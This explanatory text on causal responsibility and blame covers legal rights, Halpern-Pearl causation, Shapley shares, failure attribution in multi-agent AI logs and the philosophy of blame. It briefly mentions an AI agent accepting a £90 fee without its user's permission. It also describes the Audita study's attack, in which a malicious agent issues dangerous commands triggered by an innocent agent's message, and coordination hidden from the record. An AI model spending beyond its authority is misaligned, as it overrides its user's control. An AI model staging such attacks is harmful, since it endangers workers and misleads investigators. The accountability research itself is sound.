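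| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data processing | The deployer |
| What it must explain | The logic involved, including how it used the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | May 2018 | Formally, 2 August 2026 |

These high-risk systems include many that score people's credit or screen job applicants. The person must also believe that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

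Article 86 may not yet cover a bank's decisions. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed parts of the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so Article 86 does not cover any of its decisions. An applicant could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted that. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, a rejected applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR, provided that the bank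 drew strongly on a credit score.

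## Measuring causal contribution

An evaluator runs a causal experiment when they resubmit a refused loan application with a higher income to see whether the bank's program still refuses it. To apply the same method to agents, an investigator asks whether the outcome would have changed if one of them had acted differently. Events such as shipwrecks can't be rerun, so the investigator usually has to reason about what would have happened. But even someone who knew the outcome of every variation could be unsure which acts to count as causes.

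### The but-for test

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers an arsonist who drops a match in a dry forest where lightning also strikes a tree. If the fire needed both the match and the lightning, both are causes, because removing either one would have prevented the fire.

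Suppose instead that the match or the lightning alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have saved the forest, so neither passes the test, although nothing else started the fire. Similarly, the loan applicant's income and debts both fail the test, because each was enough for a refusal.

The test also fails when one cause preempts another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test. We still want to say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

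### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright recommends asking whether an act was a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Suppose a match and lightning both ignite dry wood, and either would have started a fire without the other. The match, the wood and the air were enough for a fire, but the wood and air alone were not, so the match is a cause. The lightning is a cause for the same reason.

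*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* adopts the NESS test, which Wright describes as "applicable to the entire spectrum of causation cases". The test establishes only whether something was *a* cause, so an evaluator can apply it to a worn bolt without deciding whether the bolt was *the* cause of the accident.

The NESS test and the but-for test give different answers about the Dresden raid. Each pilot could plausibly say that the city would have been destroyed without his bombs, which would mean he was not a but-for cause. Under the NESS test, a pilot contributed if he was a necessary member of some group of bombers sufficient to destroy the city. If the bombers carried similar loads, every pilot who hit the city belongs to a group just large enough to destroy it, and such a group needs all its members, so each of these pilots contributed to the destruction.

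Billy's case is harder. His throw, his good aim and a bottle within range also look like a sufficient set. A defender of the test can reply that this set was not sufficient, because Billy's rock never struck an intact bottle. That seems right, but the reply relies on knowing how the bottle broke, and the test doesn't specify how to use that knowledge.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, developed a definition that does use it. Their definition covers "actual causes", which are causes of a particular event, and not general claims such as that smoking causes cancer. They describe a situation using variables for the relevant facts and equations for how some facts depend on others. In the bottle example, the variables take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no.

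| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | Suzy throws | Background fact | 1 |
| BT | Billy throws | Background fact | 1 |
| SH | Suzy's rock hits the bottle | SH = ST | 1 |
| BH | Billy's rock hits the intact bottle | BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0 | 0 |
| BS | The bottle shatters | BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1 | 1 |

To test a possible cause, we change it while holding some of the other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle, so we may hold BH at 0. If Suzy doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

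The formal definition uses a causal model M (the variables and equations) and a context u (the background facts). X can be one variable or several, and φ is the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both actually hold. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
2. There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and another value x′ for X, such that φ fails if we set X to x′ and hold W at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
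3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The third condition removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

In the example where either the match or the lightning was enough to start the forest fire, removing one of them would not have prevented the fire, but removing both would have. The match and the lightning therefore form a single cause, and each is part of it. For most purposes, an evaluator can treat part of a cause as a contribution.

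This is Halpern's 2015 version. Under the original 2001 version, an evaluator could also imagine other facts being different, within certain restrictions. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire it, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. If B had fired and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on A loading the gun. Under the 2001 version, A is therefore a cause of the death, although nobody fired the gun he loaded. The 2015 version avoids this result because an evaluator can hold other facts only at their actual values.

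Holding a fact fixed can still produce odd results when the imagined change would have altered that fact. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. The man drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies, so the bodyguard's act counts as a cause of his survival, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote. Halpern handles this by disregarding imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already argued that defining causation requires a theory of what normally happens as well as equations. The same paper gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition.

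The answer also depends on which variables the evaluator includes. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy would have the same role, so someone has to find out how the bottle broke before building the model. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and that the best he can do is show that his is useful.

### Degrees and shares

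These tests show whether an act was a cause, but not how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility. It is 0 if the act is not a cause and otherwise 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive.

Suppose a candidate wins an election among 11 voters by 6–5. Any one of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a sixth switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/501.

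Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their degree of responsibility. It measures only causal contribution, since it does not depend on the agent's intentions, and they define a separate degree of blame that depends on what the agent believed. The measure also has the faults of the 2001 definition of cause, which it uses. In the prisoner's case, two facts would have to change before A's loading the gun mattered, so A would get a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for a death that his act did nothing to produce.

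Even Suzy's degree of responsibility is open to argument. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, no other fact has to change, and her degree is 1. But this means imagining that Billy throws with perfect aim and nobody gets in his way, yet he misses. Chockler and Halpern note that we might rule that situation out as unreasonable. We would then have to imagine that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree would be 1/2.

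As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, the degree does not behave like a probability. The degrees at 6–5 add up to 6. Someone who wants to divide an outcome among agents needs numbers that add up to one, and the usual method is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. We imagine the agents joining one at a time, credit each with the difference its arrival makes, and average over every possible order. With n agents, and v(J) as the value of the outcome when only the group J acts as it did, agent i's share is

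Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ],

where the sum covers every group J that does not contain i.

Two acts each get a share of 1/2 whether both were necessary or either was sufficient. Whichever act is added second contributes everything if both were necessary, and whichever is added first does if either was sufficient.

| Case | Degree of each | Sum of degrees | Shapley share of each |
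|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voter at 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Voter at 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| Two acts, both necessary | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two acts, either sufficient | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The degree distinguishes the cases in the last two rows, but the share does not. When both acts were necessary, stopping either agent would have prevented the harm. When either act was sufficient, preventing the harm would have required stopping both. Someone trying to prevent a recurrence needs to know which it was. Chockler and Halpern mention a case where the degree is less informative than the share. A person who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election and one who votes with the majority in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, but their shares are 1 and 1/100.

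Engineers can also use degrees before anything goes wrong. If a system depends entirely on one component to work, that component has a degree of 1. If the system has three interchangeable components, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system still works if any two fail.

Neither number settles every case. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 80 kilograms to kill them, the first company's waste was enough on its own, so under the 2015 definition only the first company is a cause. Under the older definitions, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms. Halpern is unsure of the right answer, but doubts that it should depend on amounts nobody dumped. Lawyers would typically want to count both companies as contributing, though how much each should pay is a separate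 question.

### When outcomes are a matter of chance

The equations so far have fixed exactly what would happen. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley shares to cases that involve chance. Under its version of the NESS test, an agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the outcome, and the other members' strategies alone would not. The paper then measures how much each agent raised the probability of the outcome, assuming that agents outside the group do their best to prevent it.

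Their example is two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. They crash unless at least one stops. In fact neither brakes, so a crash is certain.

| Who keeps to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both cars | 1 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Neither car | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

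The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car contributed more because its brakes were more likely to work, so not using them raised the risk more.

The shares add up to 0.88, not 1, because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars braked. This seems a sensible way to leave bad luck out of the total. But the shares only measure how much each car changed the chance of a crash, so they don't show whether the second car's brakes would have held in this particular case.

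### Omissions

Davis denies that the bystander who lets a child drown causes the death, but he counts a lifeguard's failure to act as a causal factor. He reasons that if this lifeguard had not been on duty, another would have been, or the beach would have stayed closed.

Davis reaches these results by imagining that the person was absent. In the but-for test, we normally imagine that the person acted, so both omissions count as causes. Davis could reply that billions of other people would also have saved the child if they had been there, and we don't call each of them a cause.

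We must limit which omissions count. It seems better to include those of anyone who had the opportunity and ability to prevent the outcome than only those that breach a duty. This would include the bystander at the water's edge but not the billions of people who were elsewhere. A duty-based limit would cover the lifeguard, but we would have to decide whether the bystander had a duty to help before we could say whether she contributed to the death. Whether she *ought* to have acted is a separate question about obligation.

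Suppose five people could each have saved the child, and all of them stood and watched. Any one rescue would have been enough, so each person has a degree of 1 but a Shapley share of only 1/5. The fact that someone else could have helped is therefore a reason to divide the outcome among more people, but it doesn't make anyone's own omission less decisive.

The antenna collapse involved both an act and an omission. Riggers chose an unsound method, and Antenna Engineering did not look at the plan. If a review would have caught the mistake, either firm could have saved the five workers by acting differently, so each has a degree of 1. The bolt manufacturer's contribution is less clear, because Riggers had underestimated the stress so badly that sound bolts might have failed too.

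### Finding the error in a team of AI agents

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developers need to know which agent made the mistake and when. Reading the logs is slow, so they would like a language model to do it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) test how well language models do this, using Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best judge-style method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than chance.

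Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because one agent may act many times in a log, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. A judge can therefore choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Scores have since improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, traces how possible errors spread, and then asks a model to pick the decisive one. It also reruns the older judge-style methods with newer models. All figures below are for Who&When.

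| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result in 2025 | Not specified | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Judge reads the whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Judge repeatedly halves the log | Qwen3.8-Max | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step in almost half of the logs. It may be accurate enough to show a developer where to look first, but its result is weak evidence against a particular agent.

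On 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. The labels are therefore reliable, because the inserted error demonstrably changed the outcome. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. A judge that simply read the whole log found the right step 69.7% of the time with the same model, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark.

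Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, found a more specific problem in Who&When Pro. In 636 of 811 runs from one system, a progress record in the log revealed which step contained the inserted error. They removed this record before running their own tests.

Guo and colleagues also argue that tracing where information came from is not enough. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the U.S. presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The answer depended on both steps, but only the misreading introduced an error. Their method therefore checks whether each agent used its sources faithfully. Adding these checks to a map of dependencies raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of logs where they tested this.

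All these methods trace a failure to a single error. Guo and colleagues, following Who&When, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and choose the earliest if there are several. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. It suits a developer who wants one thing to fix, but it leaves out an agent that was supposed to catch the error but let it pass. It also identifies neither error when two were each enough to cause the failure.

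### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that grades every agent involved in an incident. They have in mind robots working in factories and warehouses, where an accident gives the manufacturer, the software supplier and the operator reasons to blame one another. An ordinary log is poor evidence in such a dispute because someone may have changed it. The system works in four steps:

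1. It verifies the record. Every message carries its author's digital signature, cites the messages it responds to and states the effect its author intends. The system seals the messages so that anyone can detect a later change.
2. It removes acts whose effects never arrived. Starting from the harm, it traces the messages that led there and discards any command that did not affect the outcome, as Billy's throw did not.
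3. It grades the remaining acts with Halpern's 2015 definition and a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree. An agent receives the highest degree of any cause that includes one of its messages. A required message that nobody sent also counts as a possible cause.
4. It reruns the incident without each proposed cause. If the risk of harm does not fall by a set margin, it does not report the cause.

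The second step matters when two commands look the same in the log. Suppose either command alone would be enough to injure a worker. If both reach the machines, each has a degree of 1/2. If a safety lock blocks one, that command has a degree of 0 and the other has a degree of 1. The messages are identical, so a judge who reads only them has to give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in at least one.

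Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems and on simulations of robot accidents. The error in the table is the total difference between the degrees a method reported and the correct degrees, so lower is better.

| Method | Mathematics teams | Accident simulations, average |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
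| Removing one act at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without its record of duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

In the mathematics teams, 95% to 98% of failures were caused both by a model that made a mistake and by another that combined the answers and could have prevented the failure by doing its duty, so a judge that names only one culprit misses a cause. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita blamed no one, while the language model judges named someone every time, even though the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer.

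Du and Chen calculated the correct answers for the simulated accidents using the same ideas about duty and degree that Audita applies. Audita's perfect score therefore shows that it computes those degrees correctly, but not that they are the right measure. Shapley shares are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they measure something else, yet they had a lower error than Audita with the smallest language model (0.041 against 0.111). In addition, the judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, which is much older than the models that Deng and colleagues used.

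Audita's advantage disappears when nobody can rerun the incident. The Who&When logs are fixed texts, so Du and Chen could run only a reduced version of Audita on them. That version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time and the right step 32.1% of the time, roughly the same as the judges they compared it with.

The full system relies on three assumptions:

- The evaluator can rerun the agents exactly, with the same models, settings and random choices. If a company hosts the model and its output varies, repeated reruns give only a statistical estimate.
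- The agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, the system missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not attribute too much to anyone in 1,200 trials.
- Nobody steals a signing key, so a signature shows who really sent a message.

Exact answers also take time to compute. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Audita takes about 0.9 seconds for eight interacting candidates, 15 seconds for 12 and 62 seconds for 14. The time roughly doubles with each additional candidate, and at that rate 30 candidates would take about 47 days. Someone investigating a large incident would have to narrow the list first, and might leave out a cause.

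### Involvement without culpability

Audita reports causation as one of four findings taken from the law of negligence. Duty covers the obligations that applied to an agent, breach covers the ones it violated, causation is how much it contributed to the outcome, and harm is the loss that resulted. An agent is "culpable" only if it breached a duty and was a cause. In the safety lock case, the sender of the blocked command may have breached a duty without contributing to the injury. A robot that faithfully carries out a bad instruction may have helped cause harm even though it met all its obligations.

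Du and Chen show why this separation matters with an attack that no signature can prevent. A malicious agent sends a dangerous command whenever it receives a harmless message from a particular innocent agent, and otherwise behaves well. The innocent agent's message then really is a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of 1. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the innocent agent's degree rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable because it had followed its own rules.

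The method's verdicts are only as reliable as its list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that, if agents can make honest mistakes, no check of conduct against a fixed set of duties can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that led to harm. An AI agent that is culpable in this sense has broken a rule and contributed to a harm, which is not enough to make it blameworthy. Du and Chen offer the findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, who would still have to decide what follows from them.

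## Blame and praise

Audita's test for culpability covers wrongdoing and causal connection, which are two of the five conditions that philosophers usually set for blameworthiness. The other three are that the agent is a moral agent, knew or should have known what it was doing, and acted freely. Each condition has a corresponding reply that defeats blame if the reply is true.

| Condition | Reply that defeats blame | Example |
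|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Exemption | A toddler pulls a vase off a table |
| Wrongdoing | Justification | A driver hits a parked car to avoid a child |
| Causal connection | Denial | The captain says that storms sank the ship |
| Knowledge | Ignorance | A guest flips a light switch and, to everyone's surprise, sets off an explosion |
| Freedom | Compulsion | A clerk hands over the bank's money because robbers threaten to kill her |

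Only ignorance and compulsion are excuses in the strict sense. Others may still demand proper regard from a guest with such an excuse, and the excuse shows that he did not fail to give it. A toddler is not excused in this sense, because nobody can reasonably demand that regard from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes that many philosophers name only control and knowledge as its conditions. They do so because they are asking when a person is open to praise or blame at all.

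### From answerability to blame

Van de Poel connects the five conditions to answerability, which he calls accountability. On his account, a person must answer for a bad outcome if she has the capacities of a moral agent, is causally connected to the outcome, and is reasonably suspected of wrongdoing. She must then show that she is not to blame. If she has no good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion, she is blameworthy.

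In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) give the example of a man who slaps a woman while he is having a seizure. She may reasonably ask him why he did it, and his answer clears him of blame.

Van de Poel's account gives an evaluator a sensible order of work, but she should be careful about where she places the burden of proof. A pilot who died in a crash cannot offer an excuse, and his silence does not make him blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) points out that blame requires some standard of evidence, even if "beyond a reasonable doubt" is too demanding. An evaluator who has found no excuse should therefore say how thoroughly she was able to look for one.

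### How strict the conditions are

Levy, who thought the injured Phineas Gage disagreeable but not blameworthy, insists that blame requires control and knowledge. Many people would add that control means being able to do otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a story about a man called Jones, who is considering an action. Another man, Black, wants him to do it and will interfere with his thinking if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones seems responsible for the action even though he could not have done otherwise.

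Critics ask how Black knows what Jones will do. If earlier causes settle Jones's choice, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If nothing settles it, perhaps he could have done otherwise. Van de Poel and Sand side with Frankfurt and adopt a weaker condition from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, called guidance control, which requires that the action come from a process that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. Jones meets this condition, but a man acting under hypnosis does not, because he would do the same thing whatever reasons he had against it.

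If three people each pour a chemical into a lake and any two of the amounts are enough to poison it, the lake would have been poisoned without any one of them. Nobody would be to blame under the but-for test, so that test cannot be the causal condition for blame. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that it may be enough for a person's own action to make the difference in some scenario, which gives the same answer here as the NESS test.

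Ignorance excuses an agent only if it is not the agent's fault. A doctor who harms a patient because she never read a drug's warnings is not excused by her ignorance. People who grew up with bad moral values through no fault of their own are harder to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer could have shown better will, which may be false of such people. Others think that ill will is enough to justify blame. How strict the conditions for blame should be therefore depends partly on what blame is.

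### Strawson and Scanlon on blame

P.F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that blame is an emotional response to the good or ill will people show one another. If someone injures you by accident, you may be annoyed, but you will resent it far more if he did it out of contempt. George Sher objects that we can blame the emperor Nero for burning Rome without feeling anything about him. Strawson's defenders answer that we are then only judging Nero blameworthy, not blaming him.

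On T.M. Scanlon's account, to blame a friend who has betrayed a secret is to judge that she has damaged the friendship and to change one's attitudes and intentions towards her in response, perhaps by no longer confiding in her. This does not require anger, and R. Jay Wallace complains that it "leaves the blame out of blame". Sher adds that we can blame a stranger who steals a car, although there was no relationship to damage. Scanlon replies that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another.

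On either account, an evaluator can find that someone deserves blame without deciding who may express it. A manager who cuts corners is badly placed to rebuke an engineer for doing the same, even if the engineer deserves it.

### Two formal measures

Chockler and Halpern calculate an agent's degree of blame from the situations the agent thought possible before acting. For each situation, they multiply the degree of causal responsibility the act would have in it, 1/(k+1), by the probability the agent gave to that situation. They then add up the results.

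Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him. They know that exactly one rifle has a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of causal responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of (1/10 × 1) + (9/10 × 0) = 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had the live bullet would have a degree of blame of 1 and a degree of causal responsibility of 0.

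It seems right that the ten marksmen get equal blame, since they made the same choice with the same information. But 1/10 is a strange degree of blame for a man who willingly helps to execute someone he knows is innocent. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, but acknowledge that moral questions seem to require both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives and what they would have cost. If the agent did *a* and could have done *b*, the degree of blameworthiness for a harm, relative to *b*, is

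[P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *b*)] × [N − (cost of *b* − cost of *a*)] / N,

where a negative difference in probability or cost counts as 0. The first factor is the avoidable rise in risk, and the second is a discount for the cost of avoiding it. N must be larger than the cost of any available action.

Suppose a builder leaves a trench unsupported, with a 0.6 chance that it will collapse and damage the house next door. Supporting the trench would have reduced the chance to 0.2 and cost an extra 25. If N is 100, the builder's degree of blameworthiness is (0.6 − 0.2) × (100 − 25)/100 = 0.30. When there are several alternatives, the measure takes the highest result. If the builder could also have used a free tarpaulin that reduced the chance only to 0.5, that alternative would give 0.10, so the degree of blameworthiness would still be 0.30.

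The evaluator has to choose N, and a larger N makes cost matter less.

| N | Discount factor | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.975 | 0.39 |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that this choice is somewhat subjective. Two evaluators can compare their figures only if they used the same N and cost scale. The discount still reflects how we normally assign blame. We would not blame Bob for Tom's death if he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, even if the rescue was certain to succeed.

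To apply either measure, we must also decide whose probabilities to use. A man who drives after several beers may honestly believe he is unlikely to hit anyone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use his estimate. For the doctor who did not read the warnings, they would use the probabilities she would have had if she had read them.

Neither measure accounts for whether the agent did wrong. In a well-known thought experiment, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Under the 2018 definition, whoever diverts the trolley is fully blameworthy for the one death, though most people think diverting it is reasonable. An evaluator should therefore first establish that the agent did wrong, and use the number only to compare degrees of blame.

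The measure also assigns individuals little blame when many people do harm together. If every fisherman in a village rightly expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would probably not save the stock, so his degree of blame is low, even though the group's is close to 1. By the same reasoning, each pilot who bombed Dresden would bear almost no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think people judge a member of a group both as an individual and as a member, but they leave open how to combine the two judgments. Mu and Najib use Shapley shares to divide an outcome among agents, but they do not offer these shares as a measure of moral responsibility.

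### How people judge wrongness and blame

Hal and Peter get drunk at the same bar, drive home and lose control of their cars on the snow. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) reports that in Massachusetts Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to 15 years in prison. Their behaviour seems equally wrong, but few people would want to punish them equally.

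Cushman tested this pattern with stories that separately varied what a person believed, what they wanted and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she expects the heat to reach it, and whether she burns it. Some participants rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was, and others rated how much blame she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

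| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that harm would follow | 62% | 50% |
| Desire to cause harm | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm occurred | 3% | 22% |

Judgments about what is permissible followed the same pattern as judgments about wrongness, while judgments about punishment, like those about blame, depended on both the person's state of mind and the harm caused. Cushman explains this with two mental processes: in one, people start from an action and consider the state of mind behind it, and in the other they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it.

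People judged a failed attempt to cause harm more leniently when the harm happened anyway by other means than when no harm happened at all. The second process may explain this odd result. If Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, and he then burns himself on a stove, people looking for the cause of the burn may blame Jenny less because they trace it to the stove.

*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research and describes a challenge to this explanation. When an accident has a bad result, people may infer that the person was careless and blame her for the carelessness rather than for the result itself. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found evidence of this, but they also found that severe harm led people to impose harsher penalties even after accounting for perceived negligence. Cushman's separation of wrongness from punishment therefore still holds,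 though part of the effect of outcomes on blame seems to come from inferences about how careful the person was.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a decision was wrong when someone made it should ask colleagues that question, rather than how much blame the person deserves. Their answers about blame will partly reflect how things turned out.

### The path model

In 2014, the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed a "path model" of blame, in which people ask a series of questions and each answer determines the next question.

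1. People notice that something has violated a norm. Vaccines should not spoil.
2. They ask whether a person caused it, by an act or by failing to prevent it. If nobody did, they blame nobody.
3. They ask whether the person brought it about intentionally.
4. If so, they consider the person's reasons. They will excuse a nurse who switched off the fridge because it was giving off sparks, but not one who did it to spite a colleague.
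5. If not, they ask whether the person should have prevented it, and then whether she could have. They will blame a pharmacist who had to keep the vaccines safe and could easily have fitted an alarm.

The fifth step uses obligation and the ability to prevent harm, so the model can account for negligence without a separate process that reacts to outcomes. The direct effect of harm on punishment is harder to explain with this model.

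People do not always answer the questions impartially. In one experiment that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants read about a driver who caused an accident while speeding home. They judged him more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present. In another, strongly partisan Americans gave less weight to the fact that a violation was accidental, or done for a good reason, when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. An evaluator can guard against this by deciding what the person knew and intended before reading about their character or politics.

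### How praise differs

People can be blamed for a minor wrong but are rarely praised for ordinary decency. Nobody praises Bob for not shooting Tom, even though that is partly why Tom is alive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praiseworthiness by comparing an act with the default action, which is usually to do nothing. In their account, the effort or risk an act requires reduces blame for not doing it but increases praise for doing it, as when someone risks her life. The effort or risk adds praise only if there was no easier or safer way to do as much good.

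Their formula for praise seems to contain an error. They want the degree of praise to rise towards 1 as the cost rises. But if an act raises the chance of a good result by 0.4 and costs 25 more than doing nothing, the printed formula gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 125/100 = 1.15, which is above 1. Using only the extra cost in the fraction gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 25/100 = 0.55, which fits their description.

On this account, an agent deserves no praise for results she did not intend. Roughly, she intends a result if she would not have acted had her act made no difference to it. A philanthropist who funds a clinic only to get her name on the wall does not intend the patients' recovery, so she deserves no praise for it. She could, however, deserve blame for a harm she did not intend.

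Ordinary judgments are less consistent. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people blame someone much less for a harm he could not control, but do not similarly reduce praise for a benefit he could not control. Evidence of intention also increases blame more than it increases praise. People do, however, give more praise when help seems to come from a real wish to help. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with blame because it hurts the person blamed and can provoke retaliation, whereas mistaken praise does little harm.

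People also use "praise" to mean judging how good something is, which has nothing to do with responsibility. The philosopher J.J.C. Smart compared this to grading apples in a supermarket. A doctor who calls MAI-DxO excellent at diagnosis is grading it this way, without supposing that it deserves moral credit for its answers.

### Whether an AI system can deserve blame

Most philosophers who have considered the question deny that AI systems are moral agents. Porter and colleagues argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that these systems are not moral agents because they are "non-voluntary actors", which cannot choose to act otherwise.

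This reason is weaker than it looks. If it means that earlier causes fix what a program does, the same may be true of people, and Frankfurt's story suggests that people could be blameworthy anyway. Porter and colleagues use a more practical test for people. They ask whether the person could have chosen not to cause the outcome, for example because she was not under duress. Maria's agent, which accepted a £90 inspection without permission, could in a similar sense have sent her a question instead. Porter and colleagues could reply that selecting an option by computation is not choosing, but then they need to say what choosing involves.

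Guidance control makes the question more precise. Suppose Maria had written that the firm could not afford any fees. If the agent would then have declined the inspection, its decision responded to reasons. An evaluator can test this by rerunning the task with that message. Fischer and Ravizza also require a wider pattern of responses that includes moral reasons. Current agents often show part of this pattern, since they can refuse a request because it would hurt someone. It is harder to say whether the process is the agent's *own*, because a company trained it to respond as it does. Upbringing shapes people too, but most can later examine and revise the values they were given.

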